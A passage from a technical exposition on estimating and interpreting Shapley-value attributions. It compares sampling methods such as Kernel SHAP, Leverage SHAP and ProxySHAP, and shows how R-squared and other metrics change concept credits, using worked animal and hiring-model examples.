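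Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values whenever no interaction involves more than two concepts. For 20 concepts, that takes 39 evaluations. They also prove that if concepts fall into separate groups with no interactions between them, any single order gives each group the right total, and that order and its reverse give exact values within any group that has only two-way interactions. In their test with five players, one such pair gave the exact values for two players who interacted only with each other. The other three had more complex interactions, and their estimates were −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, against exact values of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78.

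Pairing helps less when interactions involve many concepts. If v has a single interaction among k concepts, pairing leaves (k − 2)/(k − 1) of the variance from the same number of independent orders. This fraction is half for three concepts and 95% for the exclusive-or model with 20. Pairing can even waste evaluations. For example, if a concept adds 10 points when it joins first or last and nothing otherwise, an order and its reverse always give the same result for that concept, so the second adds no information.

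### Sampling every coalition size

Stratified sampling fixes the number of coalitions drawn at each size. For each size, the analyst draws coalitions at random from those without concept i and averages i's contributions to them. The Shapley value weights all sizes equally, so she then averages these results across sizes. The estimate is unbiased, and it no longer varies with how often i happens to join small or large coalitions.

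C adds 0 to the empty coalition, 20 or 0 to a coalition of one concept, and 30 to A and B together, so its contribution depends on which coalition is drawn only at size one. Drawing one coalition of each size gives an estimate with a variance of 11.1, compared with 63.0 for the average of three random orders.

Stratifying by coalition size gives the exact answer in the exclusive-or model with one draw at each size, because a concept's contribution there depends only on the size of the coalition it joins. Pairing hardly helps in that model, but it works better for duplicate concepts. If "striped" and "has stripes" carry identical information, "striped" contributes only when "has stripes" is absent, and a coalition's size doesn't determine whether it includes "has stripes". With 20 concepts and no other interactions, stratifying leaves 63% of the variance in the estimate for "striped", while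 pairing leaves none.

Like other draws taken separately for each concept, stratified draws can take twice as many evaluations as complete orders do.

### Kernel SHAP: credit as a regression

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method, avoids this cost. It looks for credits whose sum over each coalition's members comes as close as possible to v(S). The Shapley values are the credits that minimise

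Σ w(|S|) × [v(S) − Σ φᵢ]², with w(s) = 1 / [C(m, s) × s × (m − s)],

where the outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and full sets, the inner sum runs over the concepts in S, and the credits must add up to the value of the full set.

In the animal example, all six of these coalitions have the same weight. Because the credits must add up to 80, requiring the credits for A and B to total 50 is the same as requiring the credit for C to be 30. Each concept therefore has two targets, its value alone and the loss when it is removed. These are 40 and 50 for A, 30 and 20 for B, and 0 and 30 for C. The midpoints are 45, 25 and 15, which add up to 85, an excess of 5. Subtracting a third of the excess from each midpoint gives 43.3, 23.3 and 13.3, the exact Shapley values.

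With many concepts, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a sample:

1. Evaluate v for the empty and full sets.
2. Draw other coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to w.
3. Evaluate v for each one.
4. Find the credits that best fit these values and add up to the right total.

Kernel SHAP uses every evaluation to estimate all m Shapley values, whereas permutation sampling uses each evaluation in at most two marginal contributions per order. Kernel SHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 20 concepts, about 30% of the draws come from the 40 coalitions that contain just one concept or all but one.

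The estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows, and Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for their standard errors in large samples. In a test with four players, the formula already matched the observed errors at 256 draws. They also point out that the estimates are not strictly unbiased, because an unlucky sample may not determine a unique set of credits.

Kernel SHAP can also use pairs, by evaluating each coalition together with its complement, the set of concepts that the coalition leaves out. This again gives exact values when interactions involve at most two concepts, provided the sample contains enough different coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing cannot increase the large-sample variance, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the pairs use twice as many evaluations. The evidence that pairing helps when the number of evaluations is fixed comes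 from experiments.

### Leverage-score sampling

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) keeps the regression but changes which coalitions it uses. A leverage score measures how much distinct information one observation adds to a regression. Computing the scores directly would require listing every coalition, but Musco and Witter prove that the score of a coalition S is 1/C(m, |S|). Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to m − 1, all equally likely, and then picking any coalition of that size uniformly at random. With 20 concepts, the two extreme sizes get 11% of the draws instead of 30%.

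Their method, Leverage SHAP, takes a value function and a budget of evaluations:

1. Evaluate v for the empty and full sets.
2. Divide the rest of the budget equally among the coalition sizes. If a size has too few coalitions to use up its share, take them all and give the surplus to other sizes.
3. Draw coalitions without repeats, each with its complement, and evaluate them.
4. Multiply each coalition's weight w by the inverse of its probability of selection.
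5. Solve the regression.

The guarantee concerns the regression on all coalitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated credits have a squared error there at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to

m log(m/δ) + m/(εδ).

This leads to a bound on the credits themselves:

Σ (estimateᵢ − φᵢ)² ≤ ε × γ × Σ φᵢ².

The number γ measures how badly the exact credits fit v. It is zero if the concepts do not interact, and in the animal example it is 0.61. If ε is 0.1, the sum of squared errors is at most 6.1% of the sum of squared credits, so one credit could still be about 10 points off.

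The theorem leaves out the constant factor, so it does not give a usable number of evaluations. Its bound also rises steeply with the required confidence. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the second term by five, while Hoeffding's rule for independent orders requires only about 44% more orders. The main result is that the budget grows only slightly faster than the number of concepts. The proof covers a version that randomises how many coalitions it draws at each size. The released program fixes those numbers in advance, a form of stratified sampling. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for this version too, but have not proved it.

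### Errors at the same budget

Musco and Witter compared the methods on output attribution for decision-tree models, for which a special algorithm computes exact Shapley values. Each method had a budget of ten evaluations per feature. The error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared Shapley values, averaged over 100 runs. These are the results for three of the eight datasets:

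| Method | Diabetes (10 features) | Adult (12 features) | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 0.0592 | 0.0596 | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.0038 | 0.0064 | 0.026 |
| Kernel SHAP, SHAP library | 0.0079 | 0.0104 | 0.023 |
| Permutation sampling, SHAP library | 0.0085 | 0.0132 | 0.029 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.0328 | 0.0425 | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0023 | 0.0042 | 0.014 |

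Pairing reduced the error more than the choice of probabilities did. On Adult, pairing cut Kernel SHAP's error by a factor of nine, while switching to Leverage SHAP without pairs cut it by less than a third.

The library's permutation method already uses reversed orders, and the comparison did not include independent orders. On Adult, its 120 evaluations are enough for about five pairs, each made up of an order and its reverse. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so the method would need roughly two to four times as many evaluations to match Leverage SHAP on these datasets. On another dataset, NHANES, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

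According to the abstract, Leverage SHAP halves the error of the library's Kernel SHAP. That figure is an average over datasets and budgets. Leverage SHAP's error ranged from 5% to 75% of the library's, and the reductions were larger on datasets with few features, where an exact calculation is often feasible anyway.

Mayer and Wüthrich also compared paired permutation sampling with paired Kernel SHAP, using ten players. A pair of orders gave a smaller error than a pair of coalitions, but it took 20 evaluations instead of two. Per evaluation, Kernel SHAP was more accurate.

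### A cheap model of the value function

A further saving comes from learning to predict v. The method ProxySHAP, from Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, takes a value function and a sample of coalitions:

1. Evaluate v for the sampled coalitions.
2. Train a cheap model, the proxy, to predict v(S) from which concepts S contains.
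3. Calculate the proxy's Shapley values exactly.
4. Subtract the proxy's predictions from the measured values of v.
5. Estimate the Shapley values of these differences and add them to those of the proxy.

The last step relies on the additivity axiom. Suppose the proxy for the animal example has learned everything except the three-way interaction, so its Shapley values are 40, 20 and 10. Its predictions match v for every coalition except the full set, where v is 10 points higher. Dividing those 10 points equally adds 3.3 to each concept's value, which makes the totals exact.

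The proxy is usually a set of decision trees, whose Shapley values a program can calculate quickly from the leaves. To correct it, ProxySHAP adds each coalition's difference to the scores of the concepts inside the coalition and subtracts it from the scores of those outside, with weights that depend on the coalition's size and its chance of selection. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimate has an upper bound proportional to the square of the largest value it divides. In the example, the largest value falls from 80 to 10, so the bound becomes 64 times smaller.

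With the correction, ProxySHAP gives exact values once it has evaluated every coalition. The variance bound does not strictly apply, because ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to train and correct the proxy. A proxy that fit those coalitions perfectly would receive no correction, even if it predicted other coalitions badly. Thies and colleagues still found that reusing the coalitions improved accuracy.

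Their tests on 54 datasets mainly concern interactions between players. ProxySHAP had lower errors than an earlier proxy method and a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. The correction reliably improved the credits of single players, but it could make estimates of larger interactions worse. They also explained pairwise interactions in CLIP, which matches pictures with text, using 1,000 to 100,000 model calls for about 60–72 players. The correction made the calculation there take about ten times as long without improving the result. Many of the explained models were themselves decision trees, which may favour a tree proxy, although ProxySHAP still had lower errors on other kinds of model.

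### Methods for slow value functions

If each evaluation of v requires training a new surrogate, the evaluations take almost all the time. At one minute each, ten evaluations per concept take 3 hours and 20 minutes for 20 concepts. The 8,356 orders given by Hoeffding's inequality would take 116 days. Leverage SHAP suits refitting because it uses every trained surrogate to estimate every credit, and solving its regression takes little time compared with training the surrogates. A proxy is worth adding when a small model can learn to approximate v from a few hundred coalitions. There is a faster method for linear surrogates scored by R-squared.

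Refitting also adds training noise, which Musco and Witter simulated by adding random errors to v. Leverage SHAP remained at least as accurate as both versions of Kernel SHAP in their main comparison until the noise was large.

Some coalitions need no evaluation because they carry the same information as others. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of age and life stage, where age determines whether someone is "young", "middle" or "older". Adding life stage to a coalition that already contains age changes nothing, so the method reuses the value stored for the coalition without life stage. One such dependency removes a quarter of all coalitions. Lee and colleagues developed this for filling in missing features, but it also works for refitting if the surrogate is flexible enough to derive life stage from age. A linear regression is not flexible enough, so adding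 life stage may improve its accuracy.

Reversed orders are often the better choice when the value function is fast, such as a trained surrogate with filled-in scores. They are easy to program, and the spread between pairs gives a standard error directly if the analyst treats each pair as one draw.

### Why a difference in means gives the Banzhaf value

A simpler method is to form many coalitions by tossing a coin for each concept, evaluate them, and subtract the average value of those without a given concept from the average of those with it. Because every coalition is equally likely, this generally estimates the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, rather than the Shapley value.

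In the animal example, the coalitions with C have values of 0, 60, 30 and 80, an average of 42.5. Those without C have values of 0, 40, 30 and 50, an average of 30. The difference, 12.5, is C's Banzhaf value, while its Shapley value is 13.3.

Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only because of interactions among three or more concepts. The Shapley value gives each concept in a k-way interaction 1/k of it, while the Banzhaf value gives each 1/2^(k−1). These shares are equal for one or two concepts, but for three they are a third and a quarter, which accounts for the 0.8 points that C loses. In the exclusive-or model with 20 concepts, each concept has a Shapley value of 0.05 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.000002.

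With 20 concepts, 83% of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 7 to 12 other concepts, compared with 30% of the Shapley weight. Sampling all sizes equally can fix this only with suitable weights, such as those in ProxySHAP's correction. A plain difference in means would do worse with equal sampling than without it. In the animal example, it would credit C with 35 points, because coalitions that contain C would tend to be larger and so to contain A and B as well.

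### What ConceptX estimates

ConceptX, the method that credits words in a prompt, also uses a difference in means. According to the appendix of *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, it always evaluates the coalitions that leave out exactly one concept. If the budget allows, it adds a random sample of others. It then normalises the differences in average similarity to get the credits.

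Before normalisation, this rule would give the following credits in the animal example:

| Quantity | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 43.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 80 |
| Banzhaf value | 42.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 77.5 |
| ConceptX, every coalition except the empty one | 37.5 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 54.2 |
| ConceptX, only coalitions that lack one concept | 25 | −20 | −5 | 0 |

With the smallest budget, the credits always add up to zero and rank the concepts by the loss from removing each one, which puts lighting (C) above stripes (B). As the random sample grows, the credits move towards the Banzhaf value, but they may not reach it because the pseudocode counts one coalition fewer than the total. If the empty coalition is the missing one, a large sample gives the credits in the third row. Leaving out one coalition has little effect when there are many concepts, but it matters with three.

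ConceptX therefore does not estimate Shapley values, although it uses the terms "coalition" and "marginal contribution". Its results on gender words and film reviews are evidence about its own rule, not about Shapley values. Computing exact Shapley values would have been feasible for short prompts. The film reviews shown in the appendix with their replacement words have one to five concepts each. Five concepts form 32 coalitions, so each review would have needed at most 32 chatbot responses.

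## R-squared as the quantity to be divided

Better sampling brings the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values, but the meaning of those values depends on the metric being divided. Analysts have divided R-squared more often than any other metric. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) write in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* that there is no single method for measuring a variable's importance, but that much of the literature uses Shapley values, explicitly or implicitly, to divide a measure of fit. For linear regression, that measure is typically R-squared.

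In the R-squared game, v(S) is the R-squared of a linear regression of the target on the concepts in S. The analyst refits the regression for every coalition S.

### Uncorrelated concepts

If no two concepts are correlated, each concept raises R-squared by the square of its correlation with the target, whichever coalition it joins. Suppose the target is 3A + 2B + C plus noise, where each concept has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a variance of 2. The target's variance is 9 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 16, so the credits are 9/16, 4/16 and 1/16, or 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. Adding the concepts in any order gives these credits, so sampling orders is unnecessary.

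Bell and colleagues note that, for R-squared on fresh data, the concepts must be uncorrelated in both the training set and the test set. Real samples rarely meet this condition exactly, but sampling a few orders is enough when the correlations are small.

A linear regression does not capture interactions. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study the target X₁ + X₂X₃. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each term contributes half the variance. A linear regression credits X₁ with 0.5 and the other two inputs with nothing, because neither X₂ nor X₃ is correlated with their product. Iooss and Prieur instead define v(S) as the share of variance explained by the best possible prediction from S, which is the R-squared of an ideal surrogate. X₂ and X₃ then get 0.25 each.

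If X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the formulas raise X₂'s credit to 0.30, although X₂ is still independent of both. X₁ now partly predicts X₃, so X₂ is useful even before X₃ is added.

### An unused concept that gets credit

In the hiring example used earlier to explain refitting, the model's score depends only on experience, and age has a correlation of 0.8 with experience. Refitting credited experience with 0.68 and age with 0.32. Iooss and Prieur derive the general result for normally distributed inputs. If the output equals concept 1, and concept 2 has a correlation of ρ with it, the credits are

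φ₁ = 1 − ρ²/2 and φ₂ = ρ²/2.

| Correlation | Credit of the used concept | Credit of the unused concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the output uses both concepts, with weights β₁ and β₂ and standard deviations of 1, their formulas give a difference in credit of

φ₁ − φ₂ = (β₁² − β₂²)(1 − ρ²) / Var(output).

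The numerator shrinks as the correlation grows, in either direction, so two almost interchangeable concepts get almost equal credit whatever their weights.

As with the copy of "dark coat", the null player axiom does not prevent age, the unused concept, from getting credit, because age raises v by 0.64 when it joins first.

An input that the model doesn't use can still get credit when the target is a yes-or-no decision. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) studies which inputs determine whether the output X₁ + 6X₂ + 4X₃ exceeds 16, which happens in about 1.4% of cases. A fourth input, which isn't in the formula, gets more credit as its correlation with X₂ approaches 1 or −1.

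### Fault or fair account

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this result "Shapley's joke". The user of a black-box model cannot tell from the Shapley credits alone that an input is unused. The paper proposes a different division that gives unused inputs zero credit.

With two concepts, an analyst could get the same result by splitting the total R-squared in proportion to how much it falls when each concept is removed. Removing experience lowers R-squared by 0.36 and removing age doesn't change it, so experience would get all the credit. But if the concepts were exact duplicates, removing either one would leave R-squared unchanged, and the proportions would be undefined. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, point out that one earlier proportional rule violates monotonicity, the condition Young used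 in his proof. Under such a rule, a concept can add more to every coalition than before and still lose credit.

Huettner and Sunder defend the Shapley division by citing Grömping's view that giving credit to a variable with a coefficient of zero may be reasonable when the causal relationships are not obvious. This argument is strongest when age and experience are perfectly correlated, because no regression could then show which of them the hiring model uses, and an equal split avoids guessing.

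At a correlation of 0.8, though, a regression on both concepts would give age a weight of zero, given enough data. The Shapley value averages over that regression and less informative ones, such as the regression on age alone. Huettner and Sunder acknowledge that the method assumes every submodel provides useful information, and that it does not identify causes when variables are correlated.

As with conditional filling, the credit for age can help an auditor learn which concepts carry information about the scores, but not which ones the model uses. According to Iooss and Prieur, though, a credit close to zero means that the input contributes little through either interactions or correlations, so the analyst can leave it out.

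She can learn more by reporting two other numbers next to each concept's Shapley value: the R-squared it achieves alone and the R-squared lost when it is removed. For age, these are 0.64 and 0, which is typical of a concept that matters only because it correlates with other concepts. To find out whether the model would respond to a different age, she has to change the age in the input.

### Grouping related concepts

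An analyst who knows that some concepts belong together can group them and use the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. If two of three concepts form a group, four of the six orders remain.

Huettner and Sunder point out that each group's total is the Shapley value the group would get as a single player. In the animal example, adding a copy of "dark coat" reduced the original's credit from 43.3 points to 20.8. If the analyst groups the two copies, they share 43.3 points, while "striped" and "brightly lit" keep their original 23.3 and 13.3.

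Grouping also reduces the computation. Huettner and Sunder explained the logarithm of hourly wages for 850 German men with 31 variables, which form more than two billion coalitions. They sorted the variables into seven groups, which form only 128. The regression reached an R-squared of 0.501, divided as follows:

| Group | Share of R-squared |
|---|---|
| Education and cognitive ability | 33.2% |
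| Region | 16.2% |
| Firm size | 14.7% |
| Years in the job | 14.3% |
| Years of work experience | 11.0% |
| Industry | 5.5% |
| Marital status | 5.0% |

They calculated these shares, and the credits of individual variables within the first groups, in 0.4 seconds, then resampled the data 5,000 times to get confidence intervals. The interval for education and ability did not overlap with any other, but the data could not separate years in the job from years of work experience.

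Grouping does not stop an unused concept from receiving credit. If experience and age are the only two concepts and form one group, their Owen values are again 0.68 and 0.32. The auditor can at least report that the group accounts for all the variance, without saying which member is responsible.

The credits also depend on how the analyst groups the concepts. In the animal example, "brightly lit" gets 15 points if the other two concepts form a group, and 12.5 if it shares a group with either of them. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) raises this problem for images. The official SHAP software groups pixels into rectangular blocks, which can cut an object in two or merge it with the background. O-Shap instead forms groups from edges in the image and requires large groups to be consistent with the smaller ones inside them. Concepts such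 as "polite" and "formal" have no visible edges, so the analyst has to justify the groups herself.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average of the marginal contributions with their minimum. Age adds nothing when it joins after experience, so its minimum is zero. Experience adds 1 when it joins first and 0.36 when it joins second, so its minimum is 0.36.

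They illustrate the difference with a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the target. Each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Someone who knows X₃ gains nothing from the other two. In units of R-squared, the results are:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Minimum contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

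The minimum is a way to select features. It doesn't divide R-squared, because the results need not add up to the total. It relies on a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, under which a concept that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition that contains the first. A minimum of zero then means that the concept is redundant given all the others.

"Brightly lit" breaks the condition in the animal example. It adds nothing on its own, so its minimum contribution is zero, but removing it from the full set lowers the score by 30 points. MinShap would discard it, and in the exclusive-or model it would discard every concept. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that concepts never appear irrelevant through accidental cancellation.

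Removing each concept from the full set is a more direct test of redundancy, but its results can be unstable when concepts are correlated. MinShap therefore draws random orders, refits the model at each step, and keeps a feature only if its smallest contribution exceeds a threshold that allows for noise. A feature that is redundant given eight others comes after all eight in one ninth of all possible orders, so the chance that this never happens in 50 random orders is about 0.3%.

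Zheng and Raskutti tested MinShap on four simulated problems with 20 features and 3,000 cases, using 50 orders and boosted decision trees. They measured how closely the sets of selected features agreed across simulations, where 1 means always the same. MinShap scored 0.78 to 0.98, and the removal test scored 0.67 to 0.74. Repeating the removal test on many subsamples raised its score to between 0.72 and 1.00, but took much longer.

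MinShap did worse with small samples and when many features were relevant, because an unlucky estimate in a single order is enough to discard a useful feature. It may also have discarded useful features in a real dataset of Californian house prices. With random forests, it selected only income, latitude and longitude, and predictions from these had a mean squared error of 0.346. The removal test selected seven features, with an error of 0.320. Zheng and Raskutti suggest applying MinShap to human-understandable concepts and to features extracted from inside neural networks, but have not tested either.

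### In-sample and held-out R-squared

An analyst can measure R-squared on the data used to fit the regression (in-sample) or on new data (held-out). Adding a concept never lowers in-sample R-squared, because the regression can give the new concept a weight of zero. No concept therefore gets negative credit, but useless concepts usually get some positive credit. With 100 cases and 20 concepts unrelated to the target, the expected in-sample R-squared is about 0.20, which is an average credit of 0.01 per concept.

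On fresh data, the weights that fitted the noise make the predictions worse. If the concept scores are normally distributed, the same regression has an R-squared of around −0.25, and the average credit is slightly below zero. A negative credit means that adding the concept made the predictions worse on average over all orders, not that the concept lowers the model's score.

The sum of the credits also depends on the baseline used for R-squared. Bell and colleagues subtract the training mean of the target from both the training and test data, so the empty coalition scores exactly zero. If the analyst instead measures total variation around the test mean, predicting the training mean scores slightly below zero. The credits then add up to the R-squared of the full set minus that negative score.

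The toy example, which divided a total R-squared of 0.92 into credits of 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, shows how much one bad regression can affect the credits. The target was 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1 times the three features, plus noise, with 50 cases for training and 50 for testing. The third feature added almost nothing in the four orders where it joined second or last. In the two orders where it joined first, its R-squared was −0.43, which accounts for its credit of −0.14. The feature that joined next got credit for recovering that loss. In one order, feature 1 added 1.25, even though R-squared cannot exceed 1.

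Bell and colleagues' formula for generating the data implies a very different value for the third feature. With unlimited data, a regression on this feature alone would have an R-squared of 0.19, because the feature is correlated with the other two. The credits would then be 0.48, 0.36 and 0.06, all positive. A sample of 50 would be very unlikely to give an R-squared of −0.43 instead. The correlation between this feature and the target is also −0.43, so the published table may list the correlation instead of the R-squared by mistake.

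### The model's score or the true label

The target determines what a total below 1 means. Suppose three concepts are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. The hiring model's score is 3 × experience + tone, while an applicant's true quality is 3 × experience + 2 × education, plus unpredictable variation with a variance of 12. With unlimited data, the credits are:

| Target | Experience | Education | Tone | Total |
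|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| True quality | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.52 |

The concepts explain all of the model's behaviour, even though the total is only 0.52. The missing 0.48 is variation in quality that no concept could predict. When the target is the score of a deterministic model, a total below 1 on ample data means that the list lacks a concept, the concept scores contain errors, or the surrogate is too simple.

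Each concept's share of R-squared can also depend on whether the target score is a probability or its log odds. Log odds spread out values near 0 and 1, so concepts that distinguish very likely from almost certain cases may gain credit. Multiplying the target by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves each variable's share unchanged, as Huettner and Sunder note.

### Faster calculation for linear regression

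Linear regressions have a structure that Bell and colleagues exploit in least-squares Shapley performance attribution. They combine three known techniques:

1. They compress the data once. A standard matrix calculation, the QR factorisation, replaces the training data with a table that has only as many rows as there are features, without changing the solution of any regression. The test data can be compressed in the same way.
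2. They fit all the regressions in an order together. Another QR factorisation reduces each feature to the part that the earlier ones cannot predict. The weights for every coalition in the order then follow at about the cost of fitting one regression.
3. They can choose orders that are spread more evenly than random ones. A sequence of points that fills a cube evenly supplies one number per feature, and sorting these numbers gives an order.

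With N training cases, p features and K orders, the computation falls from being proportional to KNp³ to being proportional to Np² + Kp³. The number of cases therefore affects only the computation needed for the initial compression.

Bell and colleagues timed the method on artificial data with 100 correlated features and 100,000 cases each for training and testing. It processed 8,192 orders in 9 minutes and 12 seconds, or 67.4 milliseconds per order. Ordinary refitting took 33.3 seconds per order, about 500 times as long, so the same number of orders would have taken more than three days. In a larger test with 1,000 features and a million cases each for training and testing, the method ran on four graphics processors. It compressed the data in 27 seconds, then brought the estimated overall error below 0.001 in less than four minutes.

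Adding the reverse of each order often more than doubled the speed of convergence, but helped little when the features were strongly correlated. The method also works with cross-validation and with ridge regression, which reduces the damage from noisy concepts by keeping the weights small. For a lasso, only the compression helps.

### R-squared shares from one fixed model

Redell (2019), in *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models*, avoids refitting altogether. He trains one model on all the features and computes the SHAP values of its predictions, then divides R-squared as follows:

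1. Calculate the model's R-squared as the variance of its predictions divided by that variance plus the variance of its errors. This version always lies between 0 and 1.
2. For each feature, subtract its SHAP value from every prediction and measure the variance of the new errors.
3. Give the feature a raw share of 1 − (old error variance / new error variance), or zero if this is negative.
4. Rescale the raw shares so that they add up to the model's R-squared.

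Refitting measures how well a regression could predict without a concept, while Redell's method measures how much worse the existing predictions become when the concept's SHAP values are removed. For the hiring model, if the surrogate uses only experience, age has a SHAP value of zero under independent filling and gets no share, compared with 0.32 under refitting. Redell's method also gives zero to a feature that makes predictions worse, so it never produces the negative credits possible with held-out R-squared.

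Redell recommends reporting a second number, the share of the explained variance that belongs uniquely to single features. To calculate it, he sums the increases in error variance from step 2 and divides by the variance the model explains. He trained boosted decision trees to predict the quality of white wine and the area burned in forest fires, using about 30 to 9,000 trees. As R-squared rose from 0.05 to 0.50, the unique share fell from 0.88 to 0.68 for wine and from 0.86 to 0.67 for fires, while the division among features looked fairly stable. He measured everything on the training data and leaves open whether test data would be better.

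However, the unique share can exceed 1. If a model adds two features with equal weights and a correlation of −0.5, removing either feature's SHAP values adds as much error variance as the whole model explains, so the two removals together give a share of 2.

A more serious problem arises when the model fits well. Suppose its prediction is 3A + B, where A and B are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. A contributes nine times as much variance as B. The two methods divide R-squared as follows:

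| Error variance | R-squared | Refitting: A and B | Redell: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.42 and 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 and 0.10 | 0.52 and 0.47 |

When the errors are tiny, removing either feature multiplies the error variance many times, so both raw shares are close to 1. The shares still rank the features correctly, but their sizes barely reflect how much each feature contributes. This affects concept attribution in particular, because an analyst who uses the model's own score as the target wants a surrogate that predicts that score almost perfectly.

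## How the choice of metric reorders the concepts

R-squared is only one of the metrics an analyst can divide among concepts. For the same model and concepts, another metric can change both the shares and the ranking. This can happen even with unlimited data, uncorrelated concepts and an exact calculation over every coalition.

### Two concepts, six divisions

Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant 10 points for a national award and 2 points for a degree. One applicant in ten has the award, half have the degree, and the two are independent. The model invites everyone who scores above 1, so either one is enough.

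For each coalition, an auditor has unlimited data and uses the best possible surrogate for the metric in question. The table gives each concept's share of the total credit:

| Target | Metric | Award | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | R-squared | 90% | 10% |
| Score | Reduction in mean absolute error | 50% | 50% |
| Decision | R-squared | 14% | 86% |
| Decision | Reduction in log loss | 16% | 84% |
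| Decision | AUC above 0.5 | 14% | 86% |
| Decision | Accuracy | 6% | 94% |

AUC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a random invited applicant above a random rejected one, counting a tie as half. A surrogate with no information has an AUC of 0.5, so the auditor divides only the excess over 0.5 among the concepts.

The first row follows from how much each concept contributes to the variance of the score. A concept that adds w points and is present with probability p contributes w²p(1 − p), which is 100 × 0.09 = 9 for the award and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the degree.

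For absolute error, the best guess is the median. Scores of 0 and 2 each occur in 45% of cases, and scores of 10 and 12 each occur in 5%. With no concepts, the best guess is 2, and the average error is

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.8.

Given only the award, the surrogate can predict 1 or 11 and is always off by one point. Given only the degree, it predicts 0 or 2, which is right for nine applicants in ten and 10 points too low for the tenth. The average error is 1 in both cases. Each concept therefore reduces the average error by 0.8 when it is added first and by 1.0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.9. Squared error treats the two cases very differently, because one 10-point error counts as much as a hundred one-point errors.

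In the accuracy row, the surrogate predicts the decision. The model invites 55% of applicants, so a surrogate with no concepts always predicts "invite" and is 55% accurate. Adding only the award leaves accuracy at 55%. The model invites everyone with the award and half of those without it, and no prediction for the group without it can be right more than half the time. Adding only the degree raises accuracy to 95%, because the only mistakes are the 5% of applicants who have the award but no degree. With both concepts, accuracy is 100%. The award therefore adds 0 points when added first and 5 when added second, for an average of 2.5. The degree adds 40 or 45, for an average of 42.5.

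Log loss gives the award more credit than accuracy does. When the surrogate's input shows that an applicant has no award, its predicted probability of an invitation falls from 55% to 50%. This change improves the surrogate's probabilities without making its answers more accurate.

### Changing the target and changing the metric

The first and last rows of the table differ in both target and metric. To separate the two effects, the auditor can compare metrics that apply to both targets. If she codes the decision as 0 or 1, the best guess under absolute error is the more common answer, so the mean absolute error is simply the error rate. The accuracy row is therefore also the absolute-error row for the decision. These are the award's shares:

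| Metric | Score as target | Decision as target |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 90% | 14% |
| Absolute error | 50% | 6% |

Switching the target from the score to the decision lowers the award's credit by 76 percentage points under R-squared and 44 under absolute error. Switching the metric from R-squared to absolute error lowers it by 40 points when the target is the score and 8 when the target is the decision. In this example, the target matters more than the metric, and only a change of target moves the award from first place to second.

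Both results describe the model correctly. The award moves an applicant's score more than anything else does, but most invited applicants have no award. The threshold determines how much of the score's variation affects the decision. These are the award's shares if the employer raises the threshold:

| Model invites applicants who score above | R-squared | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 16% | 6% |
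| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 71% | 73% | 50% |

If an invitation requires a score above 5, the award alone decides the outcome, so the degree is a null player and the choice of metric doesn't change how credit is divided. If it requires a score above 11, applicants need both. Only 5% are then invited, and a surrogate given only one concept can do no better than predict "reject" for everyone. Neither concept adds accuracy without the other, so they share the credit equally under that metric. The award still gets more credit under R-squared and log loss because it is the rarer requirement. An applicant with an award has a 50% chance of an invitation, compared with 10% for an applicant with a degree.

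An auditor who reports that "the award matters most" should therefore say whether she means the score or the decision, and at which threshold.

### Predictions that suit the metric

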